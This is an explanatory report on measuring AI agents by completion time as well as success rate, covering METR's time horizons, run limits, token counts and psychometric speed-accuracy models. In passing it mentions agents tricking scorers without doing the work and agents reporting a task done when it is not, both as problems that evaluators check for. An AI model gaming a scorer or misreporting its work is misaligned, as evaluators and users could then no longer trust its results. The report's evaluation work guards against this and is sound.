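# Measuring AI agent capability through completion time as well as success rate

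## What is timed: the human, the agent and the limit on a run

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools it can use to run code, search the web or edit files. It takes in the result of each action before going on to the next. Companies, academics and government institutes test agents on tasks with checkable outcomes, such as fixing a bug or training a small classifier. They usually publish a success rate, which is the share of runs (independent attempts) in which the agent completes the task. Most test software also records how long each run took, but evaluators disagree about whether and how to use those times.

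Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks and each solves 60, but one takes six minutes per run and the other takes two hours. Their success rates are equal, but a user who needs an answer within half an hour can only use the faster agent. These results also don't show why the times differ. The fast agent may stop too early and might solve 70 tasks if it checked its work. The slow one may be running on overloaded servers and might need only twenty minutes elsewhere. Neither the success rate nor the run times show how hard the tasks were, and solving 60% of tasks that take a programmer a week is much harder than solving 60% of tasks that take a programmer five minutes.

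The most common error on this subject is confusing human time (the programmer's week) with agent time (the agent's six minutes).

### How an evaluation runs

The best-known time-based measurements come from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's 228 tasks, which are mostly in software engineering. Each task has written instructions, a field for the solution, and a scorer, a function that marks the attempt as a success or failure. Human professionals and AI agents attempt the tasks through the same set-up.

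A scorer should judge an agent by what it did, not by what it reports having done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

To work as an agent, a model needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools and manages its steps. The scaffold affects the result enough that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats the model and scaffold together as the thing under test. A 60% success rate or an average of six minutes a run therefore describes the pair. Both numbers may change if the same model is used with a scaffold that makes it run every test twice.

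Evaluators repeat runs because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. METR launches six runs per task, about 1,000 in all, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff then look for runs in which the agent tricked the scorer without doing the work. Repeated runs also show differences between tasks that an average can hide. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take humans around two hours, but when METR looked at the tasks individually, the agent always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that passes a task on 75% of runs will pass three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), which matters to anyone who needs consistent results.

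Benchmark results form a table with one row per agent and one column per task, and the cells usually hold a pass, a fail or a pass rate. For SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, the Stanford table has 134 rows and 500 columns. Recording time means filling in a second table of the same shape, which takes little extra work. Anthropic's sample configurations, for example, log the number of turns, the number of tool calls, total tokens and several measures of delay next to the pass-or-fail result. There is no agreement on whether the times in the second table are evidence of capability.

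### Four durations with one name

Suppose a company gives an agent a database migration that would take a skilled engineer ten hours, and sets the software to stop the agent after four hours. The agent finishes in ninety minutes of clock time. It pauses twice to ask a question, and its longest stretch without human input is forty minutes. These four durations all describe the same job, but none can be calculated from the others.

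The ten hours are human time, which evaluators use to measure a task's difficulty. METR mostly obtains it by paying professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can and averaging the times of their successful attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which METR derives from human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time of tasks that it completes with 50% probability.

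A ten-hour time horizon means that an agent should succeed in about half of its runs on tasks that take a skilled person about ten hours. The agent itself might spend one hour on such a run, or three. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the method, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at that success rate. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions, often writing working code in one go and looking fewer things up. METR does not publish exact agent times because, it says, they vary too much with the company serving the model and with the set-up. People commonly misread the horizon as the time the agent spends working. MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

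Agent time is the ninety minutes. A run's clock time includes the model's text generation, commands that take a while to finish, queues for a busy server, and retries after a refused request. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore tracks both clock time and working time. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* defines working time as clock time minus waiting, which includes queues, failed requests and pauses for human approval. The subtraction is imperfect because, for some providers, Inspect cannot separate a successful request from the retries before it.

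Instead of clock time, evaluators can count tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, or steps, which are single calls to the model (Inspect calls them "turns"). Neither count changes when a server slows down. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what evaluations assume about capability, suggest measuring reasoning tokens or the amount of computation for agents that can choose how long to deliberate. These measures can differ greatly from clock time, so a claim that an agent took longer needs to name the unit. An agent that starts a three-hour training job and waits for it uses three hours and hardly any tokens. An agent that rereads a long conversation at every step uses many tokens while writing very little, which is presumably one reason Inspect lets evaluators count only output tokens or give input tokens less weight.

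The four hours are a limit on the run. Agents sometimes get stuck with no realistic chance of finishing, and a limit keeps them from using up the evaluator's budget. The Inspect documentation shows examples of 15 minutes of clock time, 500,000 tokens, 300 turns and two dollars. A run that reaches its limit still goes to the scorer, which nearly always marks it incorrect, so the limit directly affects the success rate. With a one-hour limit, the slower of the two agents from the beginning of this section would drop from 60% to roughly zero without any change in the agent. For this sort of reason, METR checks after its runs whether the agent had enough tokens. A user's deadline also cuts off a run, but a late answer is no longer useful to that user, whereas an evaluator's limit may cut off an answer that would still have been good.

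The remaining figure, forty minutes, is how long an agent works without human input. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures this for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The clock starts when the agent begins work and stops when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that something besides model capability contributed, such as users coming to trust the tool or giving it more ambitious jobs. A better model could shorten these stretches by finishing sooner.

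Anthropic compares its figure, about 42 minutes at the time, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and warns that the two are not directly comparable because the five hours are a person's. The warning deserves more weight than it usually gets. If the agent works five times as fast as the engineer, a five-hour task takes it one hour, and most of the apparent gap between what the model can do and the longest stretches that users allow it disappears. (The gap to the median stretch stays enormous.)

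### From a success rate to an ability

A success rate depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. Add twenty easy ones and every agent improves. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the items together. Its simplest member carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

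$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta-b))}$$

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of success depends only on the gap, θ − b. An agent with θ = 1 has a 50% chance on a task with b = 1. Its chance is 1/(1+exp(−1)), or about 73%, on an easier task with b = 0, and about 12% on a harder one with b = 3. As the gap changes, the chance follows a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flattens out towards 0% and 100%.

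The formula gives the two agents from the beginning the same ability, θ. If all 100 tasks are equally difficult, a 60% success rate puts θ about 0.41 above that difficulty, since the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4 is 0.41. The agents would get the same θ even if the tasks differed in difficulty, because in the Rasch model the estimate depends only on how many of a given set of items the test taker passed. Their times, six minutes and two hours, do not affect it.

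Like item response theory (IRT), METR's time horizon uses a logistic curve, but with the logarithm of the time humans take in place of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, who treat the method as an application of IRT, note in passing that they "ignore the *time AIs take*". Psychometricians have models that also account for response time, by adding a second equation for it and a second trait, speed.

### Some terms from timed testing

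The speed-accuracy tradeoff means that a single test taker makes more mistakes when working faster, as a typist does when hurrying. The two agents above are not an example of it, because their results don't show how either would perform at the other's pace.

A test has a ceiling effect when it has too few hard items to tell its takers apart. Ten newspaper editors would all get full marks on a children's spelling test, for example, although some of them spell better than others. A floor effect is the same loss of information at the bottom, when everyone fails nearly everything. Ceiling effects already make agents harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and that the 95% confidence interval was wide (5.3 to 66 hours) because the model had nearly exhausted the task suite.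 In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was using. These figures, like all time horizons, are in hours of human time.

A completion time is censored when we know only that it is longer than some value. For example, if a marathon closes its course after six hours, the organisers don't know how much longer the remaining runners would have needed, and averaging only the finishers' times makes the race look faster than it was. An agent's time is censored when its run hits the limit, and a person's is censored when they give up. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but acknowledges that counting them as lower bounds would lengthen its human times. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for these failures in *Robustness check of METR's time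 horizon trend*, the time horizons rose by 28–47%, but the rate at which they double barely changed.

### Three views of what to do with time

One view, reflected in METR's practice, is that evaluators should scale tasks by human time and leave out the agent's own time. Another, rooted in educational testing, holds that speed (τ) and accuracy (θ) are two traits that evaluators should estimate together from the times and scores. A third, more practical view counts only success within a time limit, so a late answer is a failure however good it is.

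Much of the disagreement is about facts. It is unclear whether an agent's completion time is a stable property of the agent or mostly reflects the servers and the scaffold, and whether faster agents are more or less able. The time a task takes a human may or may not track how hard it is for a machine. Completion times might still separate agents when success rates are too close to 0% or 100% to do so. It is also unclear whether falling success on long tasks reveals how agents fail, and whether knowing an agent's speed should change estimates of the risk from agents acting on their own.

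## The view that tasks should be scaled by human time and agent time left out

Developers of an ordinary benchmark write a test that current models mostly fail. The models improve until the best of them pass nearly everything, and the test can no longer measure progress. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein explains that anyone who wanted to follow AI over many years therefore had to compare the simple problems of 2017 with the much harder ones of 2025 and judge by eye how far models had come. METR wanted to plot all of these models on one vertical axis, and it chose the time people take to complete tasks.

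A scale of human completion time that runs from seconds to days can show how far apart two very different systems are. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can guess which of a few files is likely to contain a password, a task that takes a person a few seconds. It would score zero on any modern coding benchmark because it cannot use the tools that longer tasks require. A 2026 agent would get full marks on the password question. Neither test could show the size of the gap between the two systems.

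The result is also expressed in time, a unit that people already understand. An official can't interpret an ability of θ = 1.3 without knowing which items define the scale, while "half of the software tasks that take an engineer two hours" needs much less explanation. Cotra, who works at METR, considers this the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive.

Rein gives another reason for measuring difficulty by time. Test designers usually call a question hard when few people can answer it. By that standard, models were already brilliant when he gave the interview in September 2025, since they could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems, yet they often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that human time can give similar ratings to tasks of very different difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and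 solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. He suggested that this leaves something closer to the number of actions a task requires, and so to agency, though he called this speculative.

Models had expert knowledge long before they could complete long tasks, and scaling tasks by human time measures the ability they lacked. This seems a better argument for using human time than its familiarity. However, a very hard question counts as a five-minute task if the few people who can answer it need only five minutes.

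### Building and timing the tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the paper that introduced the time horizon, used 170 tasks. Most came from HCAST, a METR collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems with eight hours allotted to each. The researchers wrote another 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds so that early models such as GPT-2 would pass some. They wrote these before seeing any model's results on them, so they could not choose tasks to fit a trend.

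The tasks take people anywhere from seconds to hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a financial testing tool to run about thirty times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours.

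The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each and finish in an hour.

METR then pays contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks. It records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each timing, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds, so METR's own staff did the shortest tasks in a web application that stops the clock as soon as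 they choose an answer. The researchers estimated times for 21 of the longer tasks because they had no usable timings for them.

Each task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three engineers finish a task in one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of the three times multiplied together, which is two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and twenty minutes. METR prefers the geometric mean because a few people take many times longer than the rest, and because it predicts agents' success better. Using ordinary averages would lengthen the human times by about 25%, according to METR's note on the limits of the method.

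These times are how long capable outsiders take. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, since people who already know a codebase are much quicker. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore fail at a task that an experienced employee does in ten minutes.

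### From runs to a time horizon

The curve requires a pass or fail result for each of the agent's runs (six per task, or eight in the 2025 study). Some tasks are scored on a scale, such as how fast a program runs, and METR converts these scores to pass or fail by setting a threshold at human performance. On RE-Bench, where everyone has eight hours, an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

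Many tasks come in families of similar tasks, such as building a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 crossword. An agent that can do one can probably do the other, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, and a family of four crossword tasks counts as two tasks in total.

METR then fits a curve to the agent's passes and fails:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

S(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit gives each agent a 50% time horizon, h, and a number, β, that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch curve again, with log h − log t as the gap, multiplied by β. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so the chance of success is 1/(1+1), or 50%, whatever the value of β.

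An agent with h = 120 minutes and β = 1 has a predicted chance of success of 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%, on a one-hour task and 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is the task length t at which S(t) = 0.8. This requires (t/h)^β = 0.25, so t is a quarter of 120 minutes, or 30 minutes.

If β falls to 0.8 and h stays at 120 minutes, the 80% horizon becomes 120 × 0.25^(1/0.8), or about 21 minutes. The flatter curve also raises the chance of success on an eight-hour task from 20% to about 25%. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore have different success rates on both short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between about 0.77 and 1.

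The 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement, because the whole curve is described by only two parameters, h and β. Suppose a new version of the agent solves more of the very long tasks and does exactly as well as before on the short ones. The best fit might move to h = 150 minutes and β = 0.8, which would lower the 80% horizon from 30 minutes to about 27, even though the agent got no worse at anything. METR acknowledges this weakness and recommends a more flexible curve when there are enough tasks to fit one.

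The method becomes unreliable at a 99% success rate. With h = 120 minutes, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 73 seconds if β is 1 and 23 seconds if β is 0.8, so a modest error in the slope changes the result threefold. Measuring the 99% horizon properly would require almost no scoring mistakes and, by METR's estimate, about 300 very diverse tasks of each length. Horizons are therefore of limited use to a company that needs an agent to be right nearly every time.

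METR estimates how much the results depend on chance by repeating the fit 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of its task families, tasks and runs. The resulting confidence intervals are wide, especially for the newest agents, but much of the error is common to all agents. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, for example, every agent's horizon comes out too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the rate at which horizons grow than in the horizon of any one model.

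### Item response theory turned around

IRT infers each item's difficulty from who got it right. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty before any agent attempts it and estimates only the agents' abilities.

Kwa and colleagues compare METR's method with the two-parameter logistic model, a version of IRT that gives each task its own slope and difficulty. METR's method fixes the difficulties in advance and gives a slope to each agent instead of each task. For 228 tasks and 14 agents, the standard model has to estimate about 470 numbers (two for each task and one for each agent), while METR's has to estimate 28, which suits a field with many tasks and few agents.

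METR also estimates each agent's horizon independently of other agents' results, so it can add a new agent without changing the earlier horizons. In IRT, one agent's results help determine how difficult the tasks are, and so can change another agent's estimated ability. Time also has a fixed zero, and an hour is the same length in any data set. Scores in the Rasch model are meaningful only relative to other scores, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same.

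Timing humans on a task also lets us predict results on it before any agent has tried it. Our agent with h = 120 and β = 1 should pass a new 30-minute task 80% of the time. Without other information about a new item, IRT can't predict results on it until some test takers have attempted it.

The method cannot account for tasks that are unusually easy or hard for machines. If a task takes people an hour but every agent completes it easily, it is still modelled as a one-hour task, and the unexpected successes are treated as chance. Kwa and colleagues defend using human time to represent difficulty with evidence that its logarithm accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates, though they also report that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty for AI models. In a review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) thought that letting difficulty differ from human time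 was unlikely to push the results outside their existing intervals, but marked the question as unclear. Nguyen and Fithian have since fitted models that allow this difference. Their findings bear on how well human time tracks difficulty for agents, which is covered in a separate section.

### From two seconds to 27 hours

The original paper, from March 2025, reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The revised paper adds OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, and estimates the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

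Kwa and colleagues care most about how fast the horizon grows, and their argument for this is strong. If METR's contractors take twice as long as they should, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is unchanged. They work out how such an error would affect a forecast of when models will reach a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work. OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, is about eight doublings short of that, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. Halving every horizon would add one doubling and delay the date by 0.6 years. Doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

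An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. This would be a serious problem if, for example, METR overestimated how long its longest tasks take humans, since only recent agents pass those tasks.

METR also checked whether the trend holds only for tidy tasks by rating its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones that took humans as long, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Repeating the analysis on SWE-bench Verified also gave an exponential trend, but with a doubling time of around 70 days, much shorter than on METR's own tasks. METR suspects the difference comes from the human times, which for SWE-bench Verified were estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need.

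In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15, and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though it had measured human times for only five of those. METR re-estimated 14 models, and their recent progress looked faster:

| Models released since | Doubling time with 170 tasks | Doubling time with 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
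| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(For models older than GPT-4, the figure of 196 days in the last column relies on the old estimates.)

The models in this comparison are mostly the same, so much of the acceleration comes from the change of tasks. The horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it expanded the suite without strict rules for what to include. The intervals for the two post-2023 estimates overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161). Both suites show a faster pace since 2024 than over the whole period, but how much faster depends on which tasks METR includes.

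By the spring of 2026, the best agents had also nearly reached the limit of what that suite could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added harder tasks with checkable answers. On these tasks, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is roughly half the doubling time in the original paper, but longer than the 89 days in the table.

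If that pace held, the best horizon would reach 167 hours around September 2027. Kwa and colleagues gave a central estimate of mid-2029, but noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 could bring it forward to 2027. Such comparisons are possible because the unit has a plain meaning. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The November figure is close to her January forecast, though METR measured it on different tasks.

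The same update also covers tasks that are much harder to mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved at evaluation design, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. But Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers someone can check, so it does not show that an agent could take over any job of that length.

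Time horizons also differ between kinds of checkable work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. A common unit at least makes that gap visible, which success rates from unrelated benchmarks would not.

### Why METR leaves the agent's own time out

This calculation doesn't use the time an agent spends on a run. METR says it doesn't publish agent times because they vary greatly with the provider and the set-up, which is a reasonable practical concern. The same model may answer quickly on one company's servers and slowly on another's, and a scaffold that has the model draft and compare several actions before each step will take longer than one that doesn't. A published time could be wrong for most users and out of date within weeks. Human time doesn't depend on the agent, so METR can use one timing for every agent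 it tests later.

Whether agent time varies too much to be worth reporting is something that can be measured. Another reason to leave it out, which METR doesn't state, follows from the definition of the horizon. The horizon expresses how much human labour an agent can replace, so an agent that takes all night to do an engineer's day of work has still replaced a day of work. If METR shortened the horizon for slow agents, readers could no longer tell a slow agent that handles hard tasks from a quick one that handles only easy ones. A separate figure would be more useful to anyone who wants to know about speed.

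METR remarks that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. This also makes leaving out agent time seem less serious, since a company will seldom reject an agent for being slow if it needs an hour for a five-hour task. But the remark doesn't cover failed runs, which users also have to wait for, and it doesn't help anyone choose between agents. The two agents from the beginning of the report, which take six minutes and two hours per run, would have the same horizon if they passed the same tasks, even though the faster one could finish twenty runs in the time the other took to finish one.

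Agent time affects the horizon indirectly because runs have limits, but METR's check on token budgets should keep that effect small. A horizon is therefore best understood as what an agent can do with about as much time as it can use, which may be more than a customer would allow.

METR needs data on agent time to estimate what a time horizon means for the speed of research. Its note on the limits of the method warns that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI automates. Measuring how much an agent speeds up a researcher requires knowing how long the researcher spends writing prompts, waiting for the agent, checking its output and doing the rest by hand. The waiting depends on how long the agent takes, which the time horizon does not include.

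## The view that speed and accuracy should be estimated together

METR's method gives the six-minute agent and the two-hour agent the same time horizon if they pass the same tasks. Many exams for people also count right answers and ignore how long each one took. In *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, the psychometrician Wim van der Linden (2009) finds it odd to call two people's performances equal when they get the same number of items right but one of them needs much less time.

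He proposes instead to estimate ability (θ) and speed (τ) together. Each attempt by a test taker produces both an answer and a time, so a model of both uses more of the evidence. The extra evidence helps most where tasks are scarce. For example, METR has few tasks that take people eight hours or more, and an expensive run on one of them yields only a single pass or fail.

A joint model estimates ability and speed as separate numbers and does not add extra points for speed. A test taker's speed affects their ability estimate only to the extent that speed and ability are correlated across test takers.

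### From a response surface to two traits

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone made an early attempt to treat speed and accuracy together in 1937. He drew a surface whose height showed a single person's chance of solving an item. The surface fell as items became harder and rose as the person spent longer on them. Thurstone defined ability as the difficulty at which the person would have a 50% chance of success given infinite time. METR's 50% horizon closely resembles this definition, but it measures difficulty by human time and replaces infinite time with a generous token budget.

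Van der Linden finds several faults in the surface. It takes the time spent as given, although times vary from one attempt to the next just as answers do. It has nothing to represent the fact that some items take longer than others. It also implies that a person can make up for any increase in difficulty by spending longer. Roskam's model of 1987 has the same implication, because it adds the logarithm of the time spent, t, to the ability in the Rasch formula:

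$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta+\ln t-b))}$$

Under this formula, someone with a 50% chance after ten minutes has a 91% chance after 100 minutes and a 99% chance after 1,000. That may be reasonable for a page of easy sums, but an agent that has misunderstood its task can work for hours without getting any closer to success. In Wang and Hanson's 2005 model, the chance levels off at the value that ordinary IRT predicts. Thissen's 1983 model instead predicted the time from the person's ability and the item's difficulty, apparently because abler people tend to work faster.

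Van der Linden argues that much of this work confuses facts about one person with facts about a group. Under the speed-accuracy tradeoff, each typist in an office makes more errors when typing faster, but the best typists may still be both faster and more accurate than the worst. A test that each person takes once, at a steady pace, doesn't show how their accuracy would change if they sped up. A model of the test therefore needs only two numbers per person, one for ability and one for speed, and a separate model of the group should describe how the two are related.

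In 1960, Georg Rasch modelled children's misreadings and their reading speed separately, and wrote that only empirical research could show to what extent slow readers also make more mistakes.

### The hierarchical model

Van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, set out the model that most later work builds on. He wrote it for the council that runs the American law school admission test, and the journal *Psychometrika* published it in 2007. For test taker i and item j, the chance of a correct answer is

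$$P(\text{correct}) = c_j + (1-c_j)\,\Phi\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same S shape as the logistic. As before, b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The guessing parameter, c, is the chance of getting the item right without knowing the answer, perhaps 0.25 for a question with four options and close to zero for a programming task.

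The time T that the test taker spends on the item has its own equation:

$$\ln T_{ij} \sim N\!\left(\beta_j-\tau_i,\ \frac{1}{\alpha_j^{2}}\right)$$

The logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution with mean β − τ, where β is the item's time intensity and τ is the test taker's speed. Items that need more work have a larger β. The time discrimination, α, is larger for items on which times vary less around their mean.

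Suppose a task has a time intensity of ln 60, or about 4.09, with time in minutes. An agent of average speed (τ = 0) typically takes 60 minutes. An agent with τ = 0.69 typically takes 30, because exp(0.69) is about 2. If α is 2, the logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about two-thirds of the faster agent's runs last between 18 and 49 minutes. Estimating time intensity lets us distinguish a slow agent from one given long tasks. If we divided the number of tasks by the total time instead, an agent that happened to get the long tasks would look slow.

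A log-normal distribution suits completion times because they can't be negative and a few are usually very long. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) timed four language models on 433 questions in two languages. Grok 4 had the shortest median time, 32 seconds, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the shortest mean because Grok's times had a long tail reaching 508 seconds. Taking the logarithm reduces the influence of such long times.

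Van der Linden then models θ and τ as jointly normal across test takers, with correlation ρ. To fix the scale, he sets the averages of θ and τ to 0 and the variance of θ to 1. Across items, the five parameters a, b, c, α and β follow a separate joint normal distribution, which allows harder items to take longer, for example. He estimates all the unknowns together with a Gibbs sampler, which repeatedly redraws each group of unknowns from its probability distribution given the current values of the rest.

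Raw scores and times can give a misleading picture of these correlations. Van der Linden describes an earlier study of an adaptive test, which gives harder items to people who are doing well. Ability and speed were uncorrelated, but more able people spent substantially longer on the test because they received harder items, which tended to take longer (difficulty and time intensity had a correlation of 0.65). Comparing agents' times in everyday use could similarly make better agents seem slower, since people may give them harder jobs.

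One of our two agents takes 20 times as long as the other on the same 100 tasks, so their speeds differ by ln 20, or about 3. Whether the model also estimates different abilities for them depends on ρ.

### How much speed reveals about ability

Suppose we know the item parameters and an agent's exact speed, but have not yet looked at any of its answers. If θ and τ both have a variance of 1, van der Linden's formulas for ability given speed reduce to

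$$E(\theta\mid\tau)=\rho\tau, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid\tau)=1-\rho^2$$

Without the speed, our best guess of the agent's ability is 0, with a variance of 1. If ρ = −0.5, so that faster agents tend to be less able, knowing the speed reduces the variance to 0.75, and an agent with τ = 1 has an expected ability of −0.5. If ρ = 0, the variance stays at 1. The sign of ρ doesn't affect the variance, because the formula squares ρ.

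Treating the speed τ as known is reasonable. With α = 2, ten timed tasks are enough to estimate τ with a standard error of about 0.16, and the reduction is then 24% instead of the 25% for a known speed. Completion times are measured on a continuous scale, so a few of them are enough to estimate speed well if the model is right.

At a correlation of ρ = −0.5, knowing the speed reduces the variance of ability by at most 25%, and the reduction shrinks as answers come in. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, and the precisions of independent pieces of evidence add. Knowing the speed raises the starting precision from 1 to 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.33 here. In the Rasch model, each task that the agent has an even chance of passing adds another 0.25. The table shows how much knowing the speed reduces the variance of ability compared with having only the answers.

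| Answers already seen | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 25% | 64% |
| 4 well-matched tasks | 0% | 14% | 47% |
| 36 well-matched tasks | 0% | 3% | 15% |

When speed and accuracy are moderately correlated, measuring speed adds little to a test with dozens of well-chosen tasks but a lot to a test with only four. Evaluators of very long tasks may have no more than four at the right difficulty.

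A drawback of joint estimation is that it can give different ratings to agents with identical answers. Suppose one such agent is a standard deviation faster than average and another is a standard deviation slower. At ρ = −0.5, the slower agent's estimated ability is about 0.57 higher after four tasks and about 0.13 higher after 36, because other slow agents have tended to have higher ability. This is sensible if the aim is to predict the agent's future results, but harder to defend in a public ranking, where a developer might fairly expect the same answers to earn the same rating.

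### When a run's length and its result are linked

The model treats correctness and time on an item as independent once we know θ and τ. If an agent has an 80% chance of passing a task and typically takes 30 minutes, its 15-minute and 60-minute runs should both succeed 80% of the time.

Van der Linden concedes that this assumption may look daring, since the same person produces the answer and the time. He argues that if θ and τ fit well, θ captures everything about the person that affects the answers, and τ everything that affects the times. If we hold both constant, nothing else about the person links the answers to the times.

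The argument holds for lasting differences between test takers, but it doesn't rule out a link between time and success caused by events within a single run. An agent may misread an error message in some runs, spend an hour repairing the wrong file and fail, but read the message correctly in its other runs and finish in twenty minutes. Its θ and τ are the same throughout, yet its long runs fail more often. An agent that sometimes declares a task finished too early would instead fail more often in its short runs.

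A time limit on runs also breaks the assumption. With a four-hour limit, nearly every run that lasts four hours counts as a failure, whatever the agent's ability. Van der Linden designed the model for tests with time limits generous enough that people can normally finish.

He also assumes that a test taker works at a constant speed, without tiring, learning or changing strategy. Even without such changes, one speed per agent may not be enough. On the Iranian exams, Grok 4 had a median time of 17 seconds on text-only questions and 134 seconds on those with figures, while the other three models slowed down much less. A single τ cannot describe this difference between models, because τ is meant to change an agent's time by the same factor on every question.

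The Iranian study also found that wrong answers took longer than right ones for all four models. This doesn't by itself contradict the assumption, because harder questions take longer and get more wrong answers, and the item parameters already allow for that. The study also suggests that the times partly reflect difficulty. A proper test would compare how long one model takes when it answers the same question correctly and incorrectly.

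Such a test is difficult with people, who remember items they have seen, so psychometricians have seldom had data well suited to it. A language model can start afresh each time. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that separate sessions make it easier to obtain approximately independent repeats, though they don't guarantee independence. Evaluators who run each task several times, as METR does, could therefore check the assumption on every task that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

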